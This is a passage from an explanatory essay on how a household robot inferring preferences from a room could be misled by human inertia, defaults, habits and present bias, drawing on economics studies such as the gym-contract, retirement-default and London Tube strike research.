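An observer also needs to distinguish a dead battery from a missing one. NFPA figures from 2015 show that, among smoke alarms that failed to operate in fires, 24% had dead batteries and 46% had missing or disconnected ones. *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*, an article in the trade magazine Safety+Health, gives similar figures from later data, 25% and 43%. A battery goes dead by itself, but someone has to remove it, so a robot would be right to treat a missing battery as evidence of a choice. It could easily mistake the reason, though, because the leading cause of disconnection was nuisance alarms, such as those set off by cooking. Someone who took the battery out to stop the noise may have intended to put it back later.

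Among people who had no carbon monoxide alarm at all, a third said their home hadn't come with one, 11% said they had never got around to replacing an old one, and only 19% said they didn't think they needed one. A robot that assumed near-optimal behaviour would conclude from the missing alarm that all of them thought they didn't need one.

### A free repair that few people accepted

A worn-out furnace and draughty windows look like neglect too, but the owner may be unable to afford new ones. *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) describes an experiment in Michigan that removed this obstacle. It studied a federal programme that gives low-income households free home improvements, such as insulation, new windows or a new furnace. The work cost the programme about $5,000 per home. Separate research by the same economists valued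 the energy saved at between $1,500 and $3,600.

They selected more than 30,000 households that probably qualified, and randomly chose about a quarter of them for a campaign of encouragement. Field workers, many of them from the same communities, made almost 7,000 house visits, and the campaign added 23,500 automated calls and more than 15,000 door hangers and postcards. The staff then made about 9,000 personal phone calls and 2,700 further visits to help people with the paperwork. Here is what happened:

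| | Applied | Received the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Not contacted | 2% | under 1% |
| Encouraged and helped | 15% | almost 6% |

The encouragement made a large relative difference. About one household in twenty received the improvements only because somebody told them about the programme and helped them apply. Living in a draughty house had not been evidence that these households were content with draughts.

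But most of the encouraged households still did nothing, and inattention can't easily explain all of that. Field workers spoke in person with almost two thirds of them, and fewer than a quarter of those people applied. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that applying and having the work done was still too much trouble. Applicants had to provide utility bills, proof of earnings, social security numbers and the deeds to the house, then meet contractors and put up with builders in their home. If they minded that more than the draughts, refusing was sensible, and economists who see only that they turned down a free offer will overestimate how much people neglect their own interests.

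The experiment doesn't show how much of the refusal was due to neglect and how much to hassle. The campaign provided information and practical help together, so we can't tell which led the extra households to accept. Someone who talks about insulation on the doorstep may also not be thinking about it a week later. But hassle probably explains a large part of the refusal, because even people who got help with the forms still had to find the documents and live with the building work.

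The two explanations lead a robot to a similar mistake. Suppose Alice would gain 2 points from a clean vase but lose 3 by fetching the ladder to reach it. She is right to leave it dusty. But the reward in RLSP depends only on the state of the room, not on her actions, so unless the programmers include the effort of fetching the ladder among the features of the state, the algorithm will attribute the dust to a low value for clean vases. A robot with a long arm could clean the vase without any effort from Alice, and she would be pleased whether she had left it dusty because she hadn't noticed the dust or because she didn't want to fetch the ladder.

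### How well people read rooms

*A room with a cue* (Gosling and colleagues, 2002) tested how well people can judge personality from a room. Observers looked at offices and bedrooms without meeting the occupants, then rated the occupants' personalities. The researchers compared these ratings with how the occupants and their acquaintances described the occupants, and with physical features of the rooms. Different observers formed similar impressions, which were somewhat accurate. Observers relied partly on features that did go with the trait they were judging, but stereotypes about sex and race also contributed.

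This suggests that we can learn what people are like from their rooms, but a household robot needs to know what they want.

People are also good at working out what somebody did. The cookie-crumb study by Lopez-Brau and colleagues, described in the first section, included two further experiments. In one, 40 new participants looked at the same 23 rooms and drew the path they thought the person had taken. The proportions of drawn paths that started at each door and ended at each corner closely matched the first group's answers about doors and goals (a correlation of 0.89). This suggests that people answer such questions by imagining the walk. The participants also drew more roundabout paths than the computer model did.

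In the other experiment, each room contained two piles of crumbs, and 40 participants judged whether one person or two had been there. Their average answers correlated less closely with the model, at 0.76, and they had the most trouble when the evidence only slightly favoured one answer. A simpler model that used only distances and the number of doors did much worse, at 0.19. Both figures are imprecise because there were just 15 rooms. All of these correlations measure agreement with a model or with other participants. Nobody had walked through the rooms, so the experiments can't show how often people are right about real events.

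The model has one part for how people pursue goals and another for how their actions leave traces, such as crumbs. It assumes that the person was equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point on the path. The crumbs are therefore evidence of where the person walked, and the model doesn't include the possibility that somebody wanted crumbs on the floor. A robot that scored the room by its features, including crumbs, would have to estimate how much the person liked them. If it assumed near-optimal behaviour, it might infer that anyone who left crumbs on the floor didn't mind them, when the person may not have noticed dropping them.

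Even preschool children understand something about which actions leave traces. Lopez-Brau and colleagues describe research in which children considered an upside-down cup that somebody might have lifted and put back. If the cup was full of rice, lifting it would probably have spilled some grains, so a clean table suggested that nobody had lifted it. If it held a few large stones, somebody could have lifted it without leaving a trace. Similarly, the vase in the sealed cabinet could look the same whether or not anybody had cared for it.

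## Habit, defaults and inertia

People keep poor arrangements, even ones they deal with every day. Alice lifts her heavy pans down from the highest cupboard most evenings, so neglect can't explain why she keeps them there, though it could explain the grease on top of her extractor hood, where she never looks. Psychologists and economists have measured how often people keep such arrangements, mostly outside the home.

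### How a habit works

A habit usually begins as something a person does for a reason. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, describe how repeating an action in the same setting links the two in memory. After enough repetitions, the setting becomes a *cue* that is enough to bring the action to mind, and the person does it without reconsidering whether the result is worth having.

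Neal and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence. Animals trained for a long time to press a lever for food keep pressing it when they are full, or after experimenters have paired the food with a toxin. Running came to mind more readily for regular runners when words for the places where they ran were flashed too briefly to notice, but not when the words were for their reasons for running. In studies of bus travel, fast food and exercise, attitudes and intentions predicted what people would do, but much less well if they had a strong habit.

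*Time to Form a Habit*, a 2024 review of research on health habits, reports that people formed stronger habits of drinking water than of exercising or eating fruit and vegetables. They also formed stronger habits when they had chosen the behaviour themselves, so a strong habit is still some evidence of what a person once wanted. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* cites a meta-analysis in which habit explained only about 20% of the variation in health-related behaviour.

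### A box of stale popcorn

Neal and colleagues tested the effect of habit using partly eaten boxes of popcorn, the kind of evidence a household robot might find. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old, then showed them fifteen minutes of film trailers. The experimenters weighed each box before and after, then asked people how much they had liked the popcorn and how often they ate it at the cinema. Another 60 people did the same in a nearby meeting room, with music videos instead of trailers.

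People disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they had the habit. On average they rated it 2.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for the fresh. The next table gives estimates of how much less of the stale popcorn they ate, in percentage points of a box:

| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | In the cinema | In the meeting room |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 11 |
| Moderate | 20 | 17 |
| Strong | 10 | 23 |

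In the cinema, people with strong habits ate about 63% of their popcorn on average, and the 10-point difference between fresh and stale could easily be chance. In the meeting room, where nothing prompted the habit, people with equally strong habits ate only about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

In a second experiment, 89 people at the cinema held a popcorn box by its handle, which left only one hand free to eat with. Those with strong habits ate no less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh when they used their usual hand. When they used the other hand, they ate 13 points less of the stale popcorn, although this difference was just short of statistical significance.

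Neal and colleagues conclude that habitual eaters ate equal amounts of fresh and stale popcorn, but a small experiment can miss a real difference. In the first experiment, their best estimate was that habitual eaters at the cinema ate somewhat less of the stale popcorn. The overall pattern was only just statistically significant in each experiment (p = 0.04 and p = 0.03). It is safer to conclude that habit reduced people's sensitivity to taste than that it eliminated it.

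A robot that collected the popcorn boxes could learn a fair amount about taste from the boxes of people with weak habits. A habitual eater's box from the cinema would mostly show that this person often eats popcorn in cinemas. The robot would learn more about that person's taste from their box in the meeting room. Similarly, how Alice arranges the kitchen of a holiday flat may be better evidence of what she likes than how she arranges her own.

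### What a strike taught commuters

Commuters have more reason than popcorn eaters to find out whether a habit is a good one, because they have more at stake. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a strike that closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for some or all of 5 and 6 February 2014. From four weeks of electronic ticket records, they identified 18,113 people who took the Underground every weekday morning and had travelled on at least one of the strike days. Many couldn't use their normal stations and had to find another way to work. Every station was open again on 7 February, so anyone who preferred their old route could go back to it.

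The clearest result comes from 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey on all ten mornings before the strike. At the end of the following week, the share who had changed their journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had travelled differently during the strike than among those who had not. In *The upside of London Tube strikes*, a magazine summary, the same economists say that around one in 20 commuters kept a new route.

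This is the highest of several estimates. When Larcom and colleagues counted only people whose usual first or last station had closed as affected, the difference was 2.6 points. When they identified affected people by unusual journey times, it was between 1.2 and 2.8 points. They prefer the highest figure because the other definitions misclassify many people, such as those who normally changed trains at a closed station. That is a fair point, but the preferred definition has a weakness too. Someone who started a new job that week would have travelled differently during the strike and afterwards even without the strike.

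Compared with other commuters, those affected by the strike cut an average of about 20 seconds from journeys that averaged 32 minutes. The 20-second average includes the large majority who went back to their old route. The strike had added about 4.5 minutes to each journey, so on average the group made up the lost time within 27 working days.

Commuters had missed the better routes partly because of the Underground map, which shows the order of the stations but distorts the distances between them. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train from one to the other. Larcom and colleagues measured the distortion around each station. In most of their tests, affected commuters were more likely to change their journey if they set out from a badly distorted part of the map. Distortion around the destination had a less consistent effect. The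 researchers also found evidence, though weaker, that people moved away from slow lines, whose speed the map doesn't show.

Trying new routes takes time and trouble, but probably not enough to justify having stopped looking. Larcom and colleagues estimated that the average saving, kept up for four years, was worth about £380. If commuters had been weighing costs and benefits correctly, trying the best alternative for one morning would have had to cost them more than that. The estimate is based on a high value of time, over £30 an hour, since 40 seconds per working day adds up to less than twelve hours in four years. But even at a third of that rate, one morning's trial would have been worth more than £100. In the version published in 2017, they say more cautiously that search costs alone are an unlikely explanation.

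An observer who assumed near-optimal behaviour would have taken ten identical mornings as strong evidence that these people preferred their routes. For those who switched, the old route had only been good enough. For those who went back, the first morning after the strike is better evidence of preference than the ten before it, because by then they had tried something else. This evidence is still imperfect, since they had tried the alternative on a crowded and chaotic day and some probably went back out of habit.

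### Arrangements that nobody chose

People also live with arrangements they didn't pick, unlike the commuters' old routes, because a *default* (the outcome if they do nothing) was already in place. The best-known evidence comes from American workplace retirement accounts. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that changed its default in April 1998. Until then, new employees had to sign up to save. Afterwards, the company enrolled them automatically at 3% of their salary unless they opted out.

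*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) reports that, in the same company's records, participation was 49% under the old default and 86% under the new one. Madrian and Shea also found that a substantial share of the new participants kept both the 3% rate and the investment fund that the company had selected, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. The company added 50 cents to every dollar that employees saved, up to 6% of salary, so anyone who stayed at 3% received only half the available match. A robot that inferred preferences from these accounts would wrongly conclude that the newer employees were much thriftier.

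Later research has greatly reduced estimates of how much these defaults add to people's savings. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both. They compared about 62,000 people who joined in the year after the change with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. They estimated an average effect of 0.6% of income, whereas a method like that of the early studies would have given 2.6%.

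Two of their reasons are about inertia wearing off. Employees who had to sign themselves up did so over time, and they raised their contributions faster than those the company had enrolled. Many people also rejected the automatic increases. In a wider sample of 21 retirement plans, 43% of employees accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. The other reasons have less to do with inertia. Many employees left their jobs before they were fully entitled to their employer's contributions, and people who left cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

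The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because nine companies are a small sample. The investment firm Vanguard found that 60% to 63% of employees in its plans accepted the increases. When Choi and colleagues assumed these higher rates, their estimate for companies that introduced both policies rose from 0.8% of income to 1.1%, still far below the early figures.

The revision suggests that the age of an arrangement matters, though Madrian and Shea's finding that the default strongly affects who participates at first still stands. A new employee's account mostly reflects the default, while the account of someone who has been there for years is better evidence of what that person wants. But employees have reasons to reconsider their choice, such as a pay slip or a notice about the next increase, and Alice gets no such reminders about her pans.

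### Four reasons for leaving a thermostat alone

Suppose Alice's thermostat was set to 21°C at the factory and is still there a year later. She may like that temperature. She may prefer a slightly different one but find the menu too fiddly to be worth the trouble, which economists call a *switching cost*. She may never have thought about it. Or she may treat the setting as advice, assuming that the manufacturer had a good reason for choosing it. The display looks the same in all four cases, but a helpful robot should leave the thermostat alone in the first case and offer to change it in the second.

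Comparing newcomers with people who already have an arrangement can help separate preference from habit, defaults and inertia. Suppose an employer adds a health plan that is cheaper than the old one and no worse. New staff pick from the full list, while existing staff stay on the old plan unless they act. If 70% of new staff choose the new plan but only 15% of existing staff of the same age and health switch to it, a preference for the old plan probably doesn't explain why most existing staff stay on it. The comparison would be less convincing if some existing staff had a doctor whom the new plan didn't cover.

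The employer could also cancel everybody's plan and require a fresh choice. Staying would then take as much paperwork as switching, and nobody could overlook the decision. People who picked the old plan again would probably prefer it, unless they thought the employer recommended it. An outside disruption such as the Underground strike works similarly, but it also gives people new information. The commuters who switched had learned something about their routes, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done if merely asked to choose again.

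Madrian and Shea thought that their results came partly from inertia and partly from employees taking the default as investment advice. The advice explanation needs a different test. If employees see a default as a recommendation, it should also influence people to whom it doesn't apply. But Goldin and Reck point out that employees whom the same company had not enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the 3% default rate. This is a good reason to think that advice played a smaller part, at least in how much employees chose to save.

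Switching costs and inattention are harder to tell apart, and even small costs can explain a lot. Choi and colleagues describe a model by the economist Taha Choukhmane in which changing a retirement contribution involves trouble worth $250. New employees often leave before they have earned the right to their employer's contributions, so they gain little by joining at once. In the model, the trouble and the small gain are enough to explain why new employees don't sign up quickly when they have to opt in, and don't opt out when they are enrolled automatically. Some of what looks like inertia may therefore be close to optimal behaviour. Present bias, the subject of the next section, can make people put off even a small task for much longer.

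### Learning from people who go against the default

Researchers often can't run such tests, and their records show each person only once, under one default. Goldin and Reck worked out what researchers can still infer from such records. Their method uses the people who went against the default, since inertia can't explain their choices.

At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, 49.1% of employees signed up when they had to act to join, and 14.1% opted out when they had to act to leave. If the two groups of employees were alike, about 49.1% of people would enrol under either default and 14.1% would decline under either. The choices of these people, 63.2% of the total, don't depend on the default, and Goldin and Reck call them *consistent*. The share of consistent people who prefer to be enrolled is

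49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) ≈ 77.7%

The other 36.8% would accept whichever default they were given. The calculation needs four assumptions:

1. The default affects what people do but not what they want.
2. The people who faced one default are like the people who faced the other. Here, that means an employee's starting date had nothing to do with how much the employee wanted to save.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what they choose.
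4. The default only ever attracts people. Nobody would sign up for the plan voluntarily but leave it if the company had enrolled them.

Goldin and Reck could check some of these assumptions. Employees who joined before and after the change had similar characteristics, and participation was higher under automatic enrolment in every group they looked at. If the fourth assumption is wrong despite these checks, 77.7% becomes a minimum.

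The third assumption, which is the hardest to defend, is the near-optimality assumption again, now limited to the consistent people. It fails if someone makes the same mistake under both defaults, for example by refusing to save because spending now is tempting, and regretting it later. The method can remove the influence of the default, but any bias that affects people equally under both defaults will still look like a preference.

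The choices of people who follow the default don't reveal whether they want to be enrolled, so the share of all employees who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 49.1%, if none of these people do, to 85.9%, if all of them do. To narrow the range, Goldin and Reck compared groups of employees by pay, age, sex and race. In groups where more people were consistent, a larger share wanted to enrol, so those who followed the default were probably less keen. If they want the same as consistent people with the same four characteristics, 71% of them prefer enrolment, as do 75% of all employees. If they follow the default because they have little to gain or lose, the figures are 56% and 69%. Both explanations are plausible, and the records aren't enough to tell which is right.

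Goldin and Reck also suggest varying how easy it is to go against the default, for instance by simplifying the form. Some of the people who had accepted the default would then choose for themselves, and their choices would show what at least part of that group wanted.

The same reasoning applies to objects. Suppose a builder fits identical flats with a heating switch that has two positions, warm and cool, and leaves it on warm in a random half of the flats and on cool in the rest. A year later, 80% of the switches that started on warm are still on warm, and residents have moved 30% of those that started on cool to warm. Under Goldin and Reck's assumptions, 30% of residents want warm regardless of the starting position, 20% want cool, and 50% leave the switch as they found it.

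If somebody has changed the switch in a flat from cool to warm, a robot that enters can be confident that the resident likes it warm. If the switch started on warm and nobody has touched it, the resident could be one of the 30% who want warm and would set it themselves, or one of the 50% who never change the switch. Suppose half of the people who never change it would prefer warm if they thought about it. Then 55% of all residents prefer warm, compared with 69% of those whose switch started on warm and was left there. The untouched switch is therefore evidence that the resident prefers warm, but much weaker evidence than a switch that somebody moved to warm. A robot that looked only at the current position would treat the two flats as identical.

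### Whose choice does the room record?

The robot can't tell the two flats apart unless it knows the switch's starting position, and a room rarely shows this. The high cupboard reflects a choice Alice made six years ago for a reason that no longer applies. The coat hooks in her hall may be at a height that suited the previous owner. The fridge may still be at its factory setting. She has lived with all three for years, and a robot could easily mistake them for her preferences.

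RLSP's simulated Alice reconsiders everything at every step. Given enough steps, she would have corrected almost any starting arrangement she disliked, so the algorithm infers that she likes whatever remains.

The unmoved pans are much weaker evidence of Alice's preference if the robot assumes that she reconsiders less often. When it assumed that she made a fresh choice every day, thirty days of unmoved pans gave odds of about ten trillion to one that she preferred the high cupboard. If she instead has a 1 in 365 chance each day of thinking about where the pans should go, and is otherwise just as rational, the odds are only 1.04 to 1 after thirty days and about 16 to 1 after six years. If habit means that she never thinks about it, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long the pans remain there.

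So the robot should look for signs that Alice has reconsidered something. Old screw holes above the coat hooks would suggest somebody moved the hooks, and a thermostat at 18.5°C is unlikely to be at its factory setting. An accident can also help, as the strike did. If a power cut resets the heating controls and Alice puts them back to 18.5°C the same evening, she probably wants that temperature.

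The robot could also create a small disruption by moving the pans to the lower cupboard for a week. If Alice put them back, she might prefer the high cupboard or simply be used to it. If she left them there, she might like the new place better, or the same inertia that kept them in the high cupboard for six years might now be keeping them in the low one.

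## Procrastination and preferences that change with time

Alice is still putting off repairing her cupboard door. On any one Saturday this may be sensible, because she is tired or has guests. But she always prefers to do the repair a week later, and when that day comes she no longer wants to do it. RLSP can't represent such a person, because its simulated Alice gives equal weight to every step up to the robot's arrival. If the repair is worth the trouble, she is better off doing it early.

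### Discounting the future

Researchers describe impatience by multiplying each future reward or cost by a weight that shrinks with the delay. If *t* is the delay in days, the usual rules are:

- Exponential discounting: weight = γᵗ
- Hyperbolic discounting: weight = 1 / (1 + *k*·*t*)
- Present bias: weight = 1 if *t* = 0, and *b*·γᵗ if *t* is 1 or more

Here γ is the discount factor, *k* sets how fast the hyperbolic weight falls, and *b* is the extra factor by which a present-biased person shrinks everything that isn't immediate. These are some example weights:

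| Delay in days | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Present bias, *b* = 0.5, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the exponential row, each extra day takes off the same 10%, so someone who prefers one plan to another today will still prefer it tomorrow. Skalse and Abate (2025) point out in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that only exponential discounting guarantees this, but that hyperbolic discounting fits people's choices better. The present-bias formula is easier to calculate with and keeps the most important feature, a sharp drop between now and later.

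*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost anyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would be inclined to wait. With *b* = 0.5 and γ = 1, the discounted costs of the seven and eight hours are 3.5 and 4 in February, but 7 and 4 on 1 April.

How long such a person procrastinates depends on what she expects of herself. O'Donoghue and Rabin call her *naive* if she believes she will behave better from tomorrow, and *sophisticated* if she foresees she will be tempted again. Suppose she has to miss one of the next four Saturday films to write a report. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 points to her, in that order, and *b* is 0.5. A consistent person would miss the first film. A naive person goes to it, because missing the second one next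 week counts as a loss of only 2.5. She reasons the same way on the next two Saturdays and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person misses the second film, because she foresees that she would otherwise put the report off until the last week.

When the activity is pleasant, foresight can make matters worse. Suppose the same person has a free ticket for one of the four films. If her preferences were consistent over time, she would wait for the best. A naive person gives in and uses the ticket on the third film. A sophisticated person expects to give in next week, so she uses it on the first film, which is the worst. An observer who found the ticket stub and assumed near-optimal behaviour would conclude that the first film was her favourite.

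### A dripping tap

Suppose the tap beside Alice's bedroom drips, and she has 30 days left in the flat. Fixing it causes her 10 points of trouble, once. She then gains 1 point from better sleep each night, starting with the night of the repair, so a repair on day *d* brings a total benefit of 31 − *d* points. She feels the trouble immediately and the benefit later. Let *b* be 0.5, with no other discounting.

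A consistent person repairs the tap on day 1, for a net gain of 20 points, since each day of delay loses one point. A present-biased person compares her options like this:

| Day | Repair today | Repair tomorrow | Repair on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 (today) |
| 11 | 0 | 4.5 | too late |
| 20 | −4.5 | 0 | too late |

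On day 1, for example, repairing the tap at once is worth −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5, and repairing it tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (29 − 10) = 9.5. If Alice is naive, she plans to do it tomorrow. The next day she makes the same comparison, and waiting another day is again worth 4.5 points more. By day 20 a repair tomorrow would gain her nothing, so she gives up, and the tap drips until she leaves.

If Alice is sophisticated, she reasons backwards from the end. After day 11 a repair would feel like a loss. On day 11 it would only break even, and we assume she leaves the tap alone when she is indifferent. So she repairs it on day 10, her last chance, because a gain of 0.5 is better than nothing. On every earlier day she knows she will do this and prefers to wait. On day 1 she prefers waiting only slightly, valuing the repair on day 10 at 5.5 and an immediate repair at 5.

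Small changes can move that date by many days. If she lost 9.9 points by doing the repair instead of 10, she would still be willing to do it on day 11. Waiting until then would be worth 5.05 on day 1, slightly less than the 5.1 from repairing the tap at once, so she would repair it on day 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that people act when they are indifferent, which would also move the original repair to day 1. The repair date can therefore be a poor measure of how much she minded the drip.

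Even when the present bias is small (*b* = 0.9), a naive Alice never fixes the tap and loses the whole 20 points, whereas a sophisticated Alice fixes it on day 1. This is an example of a more general result in O'Donoghue and Rabin's paper: when the burden of a task is immediate, a small present bias can severely harm only naive people.

Suppose a robot arrives at the end of the 30 days and finds the tap still dripping. It knows that Alice would lose 10 points by doing the repair, but not how much she minds the drip. If it assumes that she behaved optimally, it infers that 30 days without the drip are worth at most 10 points to her, because otherwise she would have fixed the tap on day 1. It concludes that a day without the drip is worth at most 1/3 of a point to her, when the true value is 1.

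The robot would still misjudge Alice's preference if it allowed for random mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational Alice with β = 1, no present bias and the true value of 1 would leave the tap alone for all 30 days about once in 770 million times. An Alice who didn't mind the drip at all would almost always leave it, so the robot would be practically certain that she didn't care much.

A robot that knew *b* was 0.5 would draw a weaker conclusion. If Alice is sophisticated, an unrepaired tap shows that a day without the drip is worth at most 2/3 of a point. If she is naive, it could be worth anything up to 10 points, because she will put the job off unless a single day of dripping bothers her as much as the repair itself. So the robot needs to know whether she foresees her own delay, as well as how present-biased she is. A later section covers attempts to infer present bias from behaviour. (Assuming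 the wrong γ causes errors too, even when people are consistent, as the next section explains.)

### Paying for a gym and not going

Gym records provide some of the best evidence that people misjudge their future behaviour. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analyses three years of records for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members could pay monthly, annually in advance, or by the visit. At two of the clubs, ten visits cost $100. Members whose monthly fee was more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have paid $10. Eighty percent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. On average, they lost about $600 over the course of their membership.

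Gym users surveyed by researchers expected to go an average of 9.5 times a month, but the actual average was 4.17. Monthly contracts renewed automatically until members cancelled in person or with a written note, which they did an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit. Members who paid monthly were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a year, although they were paying extra for the freedom to leave at any time.

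A naive person would behave like this, expecting to exercise often and to cancel promptly if she stopped. A sophisticated person might also overpay, because a membership makes each visit free and so makes it easier to go, but she wouldn't make such a bad forecast. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation, though members may have overestimated how easily they could fit in exercise rather than their self-control. Pressure from sales staff could explain many of the findings, but not the forecasts. The study is therefore better evidence that people mispredict their behaviour than that present bias is the reason.

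A more recent experiment found a similar gap. According to Quartz, 836 new gym members predicted an average of three visits a week, but after eight weeks they were making about one. Some were offered a $30 or $60 gift card for going nine times in six weeks, but their attendance wasn't significantly better.

If DellaVigna and Malmendier had seen only the gym contracts and assumed that members chose well, they would have wrongly concluded that monthly members went at least twice a week. They warn other economists about this mistake, and a robot that found a membership card in Alice's hall could easily make it too. The card is some evidence that Alice wanted to exercise when she signed up, but little evidence of how often she goes.

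### Deadlines and a retracted study

People who know that they procrastinate might welcome a deadline with a penalty for missing it. For many years, *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) was the standard evidence on this. It reported that students set themselves deadlines with penalties, and that these helped, but less than evenly spaced deadlines that somebody else had set. In the main experiment, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts. Those with a deadline every week supposedly corrected an average of 136 errors, against 71 for those with a single deadline at the end.

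These results are no longer usable because the journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*. Doubts began when Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and found that the type of deadline had no significant effect on errors found, lateness or earnings. They didn't have the original instructions, and they ran the task on computers at double the pay, so the different result alone didn't prove that the original study was flawed.

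Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, examined the original data files and found that 18 of the 20 participants with a single final deadline exactly matched another participant in the number of errors corrected in each of the three texts. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they found signs that somebody had altered the final grades of 13 students in a classroom study from the same paper. They concluded that somebody had tampered with the data from both studies. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely (2026), in *An Update*, acknowledged serious anomalies but said he could not resolve the questions about them from his records or memory.

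Hyndman and Bisin replicated the finding that people choose deadlines. About 90% of their participants who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones before the final date. It is much less clear that deadlines help. Bisin and Hyndman's earlier experiment with students, *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (2020), also found a strong demand for deadlines but no increase in the number of tasks completed. Their replication paper describes another experiment, in which people earned $95 for studying 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they had to meet weekly targets.

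Even the demand for deadlines isn't clear evidence of sophistication. The economist Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered people contracts that committed them to a certain level of gym attendance. People who had greater self-control problems, or thought they did, were no more likely to accept. Many people accepted both a contract to go more often and one to go less often, which suggests some hadn't thought the offer through.

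If Alice has written "door by Friday" on a note on the fridge, the note gives the robot good evidence that she wants the door fixed, even if that Friday was three weeks ago. It is weaker evidence that she knows she procrastinates. The missed date doesn't prove that she is present-biased either. Hyndman and Bisin describe a model in which the trouble of doing a task varies from day to day, so a perfectly consistent person waits for an easy day and may miss the date if none comes.

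### When the right human model is not enough

The robot in the tap example went wrong because it had the wrong model of Alice. In a paper that first appeared in December 2024, Skalse and Abate asked what an observer could learn with the right model. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can then exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefit afterwards. Buying is worth −1 point, exercising −16, and the benefit 30. She discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1 / (1 + *t*).

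Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it is better than going home, which is worth 0. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

and she would now rather go home. A naive person therefore buys the membership and doesn't use it. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to her original plan and exercises. They turn each of these characters into a Boltzmann-style human model.

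They then make the observer's task as easy as possible. The observer knows which of the three models is correct, the exact discounting rule, the value of β and the transition rules, and has unlimited data on what the person does in every situation. The result holds for environments that always end within a fixed number of steps, provided that the person's choices affect the chance of reaching at least one state. It compares her behaviour with the best policy for someone who discounts exponentially with factor γ. Unless γ happens to equal the weight that she gives to the next step, then for every reward function R₁ there is another, R₂, such that:

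1. She behaves in exactly the same way under R₁ and R₂.
2. R₁ and R₂ have different best policies under exponential discounting with γ.

In the gym example, the weight on the next step is 1/2, so the result holds for every γ except 0.5. A companion theorem covers people whose discounting differs only at later steps, but it shows only that the problem arises in some environments.

We can see why by constructing a second reward function for the naive gym member. In the first column below she wants to be fit. In the second she gets no benefit from exercise but likes owning a membership:

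| | Wants to be fit | Likes owning a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefit afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Chance that she buys (β = 1) | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that she then exercises (β = 1) | 27% | 27% |
| Best plan without discounting | buy and exercise | buy and go home |

Boltzmann choices show only how much better one action seems than another in the same situation. In both columns, buying seems 1 point better than going home, and exercising later seems 1 point worse, so the two women behave identically however long we watch. But without discounting, exercising is the best plan for one woman and a waste of effort for the other. For someone who discounts exponentially, this ambiguity would be harmless if we used her own γ, because the action she chose most often would also be the best.

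The theorem allows any reward function, but a real observer would know that some are more likely than others. Few people enjoy paying for a gym card, so we could reasonably consider the second column unlikely. New options could also help. If the gym offered a membership that obliged members to exercise, the woman who wants to be fit would value it as highly as the ordinary one, since she expects to exercise anyway. The woman who likes owning a membership would value it half as much. But a robot that finds an unused card in a hall is in a much worse position than Skalse and Abate's observer, because it has neither unlimited data nor the correct human model.

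### Which preference counts

Even if the robot knew Alice's reward function, it might not know what to do for her. When she has second thoughts at the gym, the best outcome could be the exercise she planned or the evening at home she now prefers.

O'Donoghue and Rabin side with the plan. They judge outcomes from the viewpoint of an imaginary day before the first, when the person has nothing to do yet and weights all future days equally. By this standard Alice should fix the tap on day 1, and every day of delay is a mistake.

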